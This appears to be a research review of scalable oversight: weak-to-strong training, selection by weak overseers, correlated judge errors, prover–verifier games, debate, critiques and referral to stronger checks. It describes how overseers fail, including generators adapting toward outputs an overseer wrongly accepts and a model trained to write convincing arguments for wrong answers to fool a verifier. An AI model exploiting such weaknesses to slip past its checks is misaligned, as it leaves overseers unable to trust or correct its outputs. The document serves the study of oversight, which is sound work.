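On language tasks, GPT-4 typically recovered about half of the gap when trained on labels from a model at roughly GPT-2's level. Burns and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 had already learned most of what the tasks required in pretraining, so the labels only needed to elicit it. They then added a training term that rewarded confident answers even when these contradicted the labels. When the two models differed most in size, this raised the median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%.

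Training the stronger model on the overseer's labels changes every later answer, including answers to questions the overseer could not judge. Selection only affects outputs the overseer inspects, and it requires several candidates each time. However, a trained model, or student, can also learn the overseer's mistakes. Students much larger than their overseers often improved at first, then got worse before they had seen all the training examples once. A student that perfectly fitted unlimited weak labels would copy its overseer and perform no better. In the theoretical setting of *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025), training on weak labels does not generally converge on the right answers, because both the labels and the model's prior knowledge are biased. With selection, an overseer's mistake affects one output without changing the model.

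PGR is measured from the supervisor's accuracy, while the share of headroom recovered is measured from the strong model's own, so the two are not comparable. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reports averages over 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks. The strong models were right 75.1% of the time before training, 82.5% after training on weak labels and 86.3% after training on correct ones. The supervisors were right 79.2% of the time, so the PGR was 46%. Measured from the strong models' initial accuracy, training on weak labels achieved 66% of the gain from training on correct ones. The supervisors were smaller than the strong models, but they had been fine-tuned for the tasks and were initially better at them.

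The two methods can also be combined by using weak labels to train a strong model as the selector. Burns and colleagues tried this with a reward model for ChatGPT, their least successful case, and usually recovered only about 10% of the gap. Wen, Qiu and colleagues report much better results in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* on a similar task, in which a 4-billion-parameter model learned from a half-billion-parameter model to predict which of two chat responses people prefer. Two researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. Nine AI agents then spent five days inventing and testing methods and recovered 97%.

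The agents could submit predictions any number of times and see how each method scored against the correct labels. Nobody would have such scores for work that humans can't judge. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the agents' best methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with production training, accuracy rose by half a point, which could be due to chance.

Other researchers improve the labels by selecting among them. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) trains a classifier to predict which questions the strong model can already answer, and relies less on weak labels for those questions. With GPT-2 as the supervisor, this raised PGR from −11% to 15% on one set of yes-or-no questions and from 61% to 65% on a set of science questions. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the supervisor's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct. Training on the trusted labels often works as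 well as training on correct labels.

Leike describes using such training on tasks that nobody can evaluate as a "leap of faith on generalization". Selection avoids this leap only if the overseer can judge the outputs on those tasks.

### When the chosen outputs become training data

Developers can also use an overseer's verdicts to reward the strong model during training. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analyse the training method described earlier, which rewards each answer relative to others for the same prompt. Let w be the probability that the model gives a wrong answer, and let J again be the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, here the overseer's. In their model, w changes at the rate

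dw/dt = −η · (J/σ) · w²(1 − w)²

where η sets the speed of training and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. If J is above zero, wrong answers eventually disappear, however noisy the verdicts are, unless the model never gives a right answer in the first place. If J is below zero, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on Python problems with artificial errors in the rewards, and its accuracy rose or fell as the sign of J predicted.

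Repeatedly training the generator on the answers the selector accepts seems to remove the precision ceiling on selection. The lenient selector from earlier accepts 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, so if the generator is right 30% of the time, selection alone cannot raise accuracy above 66%. But if developers train the generator to imitate the accepted answers exactly, then repeat the process, each round multiplies the odds of a right answer by 4.5. Accuracy rises from 30% to 66%, then 90%, then 97.5%.

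The repeated gains require the error rates to stay the same. Suppose the selector always accepts one particular fifth of the wrong answers and never accepts the rest. After one round, the only wrong answers left are ones it always accepts. It still rejects a tenth of the right answers, so J is negative on the remaining answers and the next round lowers accuracy from 66% to 63%.

Real test suites seem to fall somewhere between these cases. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studies training with programming tests that accept some wrong programs. Wrong programs did not become more common overall in any of three model families. But this average does not show that close to half of the reward that leaked through the tests went to programs with real bugs, mostly on tasks the researchers could identify in advance by analysing them.

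### Rare harmful outputs

An overseer that improves average quality may still do little about rare, serious failures. Suppose 1% of candidates are harmful, and the overseer accepts half of the harmful ones and 95% of the good ones. If the system returns a random accepted candidate, the chance that it is harmful is

0.01 × 0.5 / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.95) ≈ 0.53%

The rate of harmful answers stays at 0.53% however many candidates the system draws. Across a million answers, selection would reduce the number of harmful ones from 10,000 to about 5,300. The overseer's verdicts are right almost 95% of the time, but they would be right 99% of the time if it accepted everything. An overseer that still accepts 95% of good outputs would have to miss fewer than 1% of harmful ones to bring the rate down to one in 10,000.

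The share of harmful outputs that an overseer misses is also hard to measure. A random sample of 1,000 outputs contains only about ten harmful ones, so an estimate that half get through could easily be wrong by 30 percentage points. A much better estimate requires a far larger sample or deliberately produced harmful examples, which may be easier to spot than real ones.

The calculation assumes that every input has the same small chance of a harmful candidate. But the average could be the same if all candidates were harmful for 1% of inputs and none were for the rest. A model might, for example, repeat the same false claim about a particular drug in every sample. The next table shows the share of inputs for which the system returns a harmful answer if the overseer judges each candidate independently.

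| Candidates | Harm spread evenly over inputs | All harm on 1% of inputs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50% | 0.50% |
| 2 | 0.53% | 0.75% |
| 4 | 0.53% | 0.94% |
| 10 | 0.53% | 1.00% |

If every candidate shares a flaw, the only safe choice is to reject them all. Each additional candidate gives the overseer another chance to be fooled, so drawing more of them weakens the protection that rejection provides.

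The number of candidates the overseer rejects can help identify flawed inputs. In this example, it rejects at least four of ten candidates on 83% of the flawed inputs but on only 0.1% of the others. A system that withheld its answer after four rejections would prevent most of the harm and rarely withhold an answer on the other inputs. This works only if the overseer notices the flaw in some candidates. If it misses the same false belief every time, it accepts all ten, and generating more candidates would not reveal the problem.

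### Do the overseer and the model make the same mistakes?

An overseer is most likely to miss a mistake that it would have made itself. Goel and colleagues measure how similar two models' mistakes are with a score called CAPA:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Observed agreement is the chance that the two models pick the same option on a multiple-choice question, given the probabilities they assign to each option. Expected agreement is the agreement their accuracies would produce if their mistakes were independent. A score of 0 means no more agreement than expected, and higher scores mean more similar mistakes.

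Goel and colleagues had nine models judge other models' written answers without an answer key. The judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them (average correlation 0.84). Part of this reflects accuracy, since good models resemble each other by being right, but the correlation remained between 0.35 and 0.65 after they controlled for the judged model's accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, even though Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice versions of the questions and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

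Among 130 models, more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found the same trend in a larger set of models. On one leaderboard of four-option questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with a third of the time if they had chosen randomly among the wrong options.

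Kim and colleagues also used models' own answers to grade other models. The judges overrated models weaker than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers that matched their own, and underrated stronger models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A weak overseer that compares a strong model's answers with its own would therefore reject them where the strong model is better.

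Adding overseers helps less if they make the same mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had models choose the better of two responses and measured the correlation between the models' errors. The table gives results on RewardBench, a general test of judges, and PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons.

| Judges | Error correlation, RewardBench | Majority right, RewardBench | Error correlation, safety | Majority right, safety |
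|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 0.20 | 70.5% | 0.29 | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 0.56 | 93.3% | 0.60 | 68.0% |
| Six frontier models and the five open ones | 0.19 | 91.5% | 0.25 | 71.3% |

On RewardBench, GPT, Claude and Grok all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. If n judges have an average error correlation of r, they carry about as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)r) independent judges, so these three are equivalent to about 1.4. The correlation between frontier models hardly changed when Hossain and colleagues adjusted for how hard the small models found each comparison, so differences in difficulty explain little of it. The safety set has only 300 comparisons, so the small differences in accuracy on it could be due to chance.

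If two overseers with the same error rates both have to accept an output in the earlier harm example, the harmful share falls from 0.53% to 0.28% when their errors are independent, but only to 0.42% when their errors have a correlation of 0.56.

A weak overseer may partly avoid this problem. Hossain and colleagues found an average error correlation of only 0.07 between a frontier model and a small open model. Goel and colleagues found that weak-to-strong training helped more when the two models' mistakes differed. But this difference helps only if the overseer can recognize the strong model's errors, and weak verifiers detect fewer errors as generators get stronger.

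### When the generator adapts to its selector

An overseer's error rates are measured on a particular set of outputs. If training, prompting or repeated revision then pushes the generator towards whatever the overseer accepts, the outputs change and those rates may no longer apply. This can happen without any intention to deceive, because the generator isn't penalised for flaws the overseer misses. Over-optimisation has the same cause, but here the generator itself shifts towards outputs that the overseer wrongly accepts.

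In the harm example, suppose the generator changes until the overseer accepts every harmful output but still only 95% of good ones. The harmful share of accepted outputs rises to 1.05%, slightly higher than with no overseer. Further training on these verdicts would make harmful outputs more common, because J would be negative. The overseer's error rates therefore need to be remeasured on the generator's outputs after every change.

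Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, trained a model to exploit a verifier. They gave a 7-billion-parameter model the correct answer to a mathematics problem and rewarded it for writing a convincing argument for a different answer. They then trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter verifier on the results. In the next round, the larger model needed more training to find arguments that fooled the new verifier, so training on them seems to have made the verifier more robust.

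### Making answers easier to judge

This contest, called a *prover–verifier game*, is meant to train a strong model (the prover) to write answers that a weak one (the verifier) can check. Ideally, the verifier accepts every right answer that the prover explains and never accepts a wrong one, whatever argument it is given.

Earlier versions of this training made the prover less accurate. Kim and Lee cite work by Kirchner and colleagues in which a model trained this way solved 60% of grade-school problems, compared with 80% for a model trained only to be right. Kirchner and colleagues call this loss the *legibility tax*. Kim and Lee avoid it by using two models. A solver finds the answer, and a translator rewrites the solution so that the verifier can check it, without changing the answer.

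Kim and Lee's solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were right after translation. A single model trained in the older way got 22.3%. That comparison may exaggerate the advantage of splitting the job, because the single model had no chance to reason before it wrote its proof. The translations became shorter and more structured, but Kim and Lee did not test whether people found them easier to check. Keeping the solver's accuracy also doesn't show that wrong answers became easier to spot. The method goes beyond selection because it trains a model to rewrite the candidates, and the training uses an answer key.

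In a *debate*, two copies of a strong model argue for different answers, and the overseer reads both sides and picks a winner. The overseer still only chooses, and the final answer can be one of the original candidates. In terms of the earlier upper limit for any selector, debate can increase the information that the choice carries about quality. Its success depends on true claims being easier to defend than false ones, and on at least one side noticing the decisive mistake. If both copies have the same false belief, neither will point it out. Leike suggests collecting people's verdicts on debates and using weak-to-strong training to teach a strong model to judge new ones. This would replace the human selector with a trained one, and it is uncertain how well that training would generalise.

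Critiques can help in two ways. A strong model can point out problems in an answer so that a weak overseer judges it better, or the weak overseer can write the critique and let the strong model revise its answer. Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the second method in *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*. A critic that does not know the right answer can still help by pointing out a missing condition or an unchecked case.

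The first two rows of the table use a 14-billion-parameter model with a 3.8-billion-parameter critic. The last row uses an 8-billion-parameter model with a 1.7-billion-parameter critic that solved only 40% of the problems on its own. The middle column shows what a perfect selector would achieve by choosing between two ordinary answers, since revision also requires the strong model to write two answers.

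| Benchmark | One answer | Perfect choice between two answers | Critique and revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following instructions) | 61.6% | 68.0% | 72.1% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 50.5% | 62.1% | 52.0% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (mathematics) | 71.7% | 81.7% | 75.0% |

On IFEval, revision did better than any selector could have with the same number of answers. Many of IFEval's instructions set explicit requirements, such as a word count, so the strong model may only need a reminder of a requirement it missed. The gains on the other two benchmarks were much smaller, with only two more problems solved out of 60 on AIME. A real selector would also fall short of the middle column, particularly on GPQA, where lucky guesses count as correct.

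Jin and colleagues did not have the strong model revise without a critique, so part of the improvement may come simply from a second attempt. They did compare good and bad critiques, which they picked using the answer key. On IFEval, even the worst critiques raised the score to 68.3%, and the best raised it to 73.8%. This suggests that much of the gain there did not depend on good advice. On GPQA, the worst critiques did slight harm, with at least one of 16 revised answers right for 83.3% of the questions, compared with 83.8% for 16 ordinary answers.

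### Accept, reject or refer

An unsure overseer could pass the decision to a better one. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) work out when a system should rely on a weak check and when it should use a strong one. The weak check gives each output a score w from 0 to 1. If the score is well calibrated, w is the probability that the output is correct.

For an output with score w, the system can refer it for a strong check, with a loss of 1, accept it, with an expected loss of a(1 − w), or reject it, with an expected loss of bw. Here a and b reflect how serious it is to accept a bad output and to reject a good one. The best policy picks the choice with the lowest expected loss. If a = 10 and b = 5, for example, it rejects outputs with scores below 0.2, accepts those above 0.9, and refers the rest. Even a well-calibrated score reduces the number of strong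 checks only if it is often close to 0 or 1.

In practice, scores are rarely so well calibrated, so Kiyani and colleagues let the thresholds adjust over time. The system's owner sets a target for each kind of mistake, and the thresholds move when the strong check finds too many or too few. The system also sends the strong check a small random share of the outputs it would normally accept or reject on its own, because its confident mistakes would otherwise go undetected.

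In tests of the method on small Sudoku puzzles, one language model proposed moves and another scored them. The strong check was a program that compared each move with the solution.

| Policy | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |
| Refer when unsure, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Refer when unsure, 5% error targets | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Refer when unsure, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
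| Strong check on every move | 44.2% | 5.32 |

With 1% targets, the system achieved 90% of the possible improvement with 54% of the strong checks. It avoided a smaller share of the checks on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. It solved 60% of those problems with about 2 strong checks each, while having the strong model check every answer solved 63.5% with 2.8. That strong model could see the answer key, so both experiments show how to use a nearly perfect checker less often, but not how to get one for work that nobody can reliably judge.

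Referral adds a better judge, so it goes beyond selection by a weak overseer, and it can greatly reduce rare harm. In the earlier example, if the policy let only 1% of harmful outputs through without a strong check, and the strong checker made no mistakes, the harmful share would fall to about 0.01%. The number of outputs that need referral depends on whether the weak overseer's confidence is low on the outputs it misjudges. If the overseer gives only a yes or no and misses half of the harmful outputs, the system would have to refer 98% of the outputs the overseer accepts to reach that target.

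The second checker also has to be right on the cases the first gets wrong. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compares language-model judges with cheaper models built to make decisions. The two kinds of judge tended to make mistakes on the same cases, so passing cases from one to the other gained little.

Kiyani and colleagues guarantee the error targets only on average over all outputs. Suppose one wrong output in 100 is dangerous and the rest are harmless. A system that accepted every dangerous output and rejected all the other wrong ones would still meet a 1% target. Limiting dangerous outputs would require a separate target for them, and enough strong checks on such outputs to know whether the system meets it.
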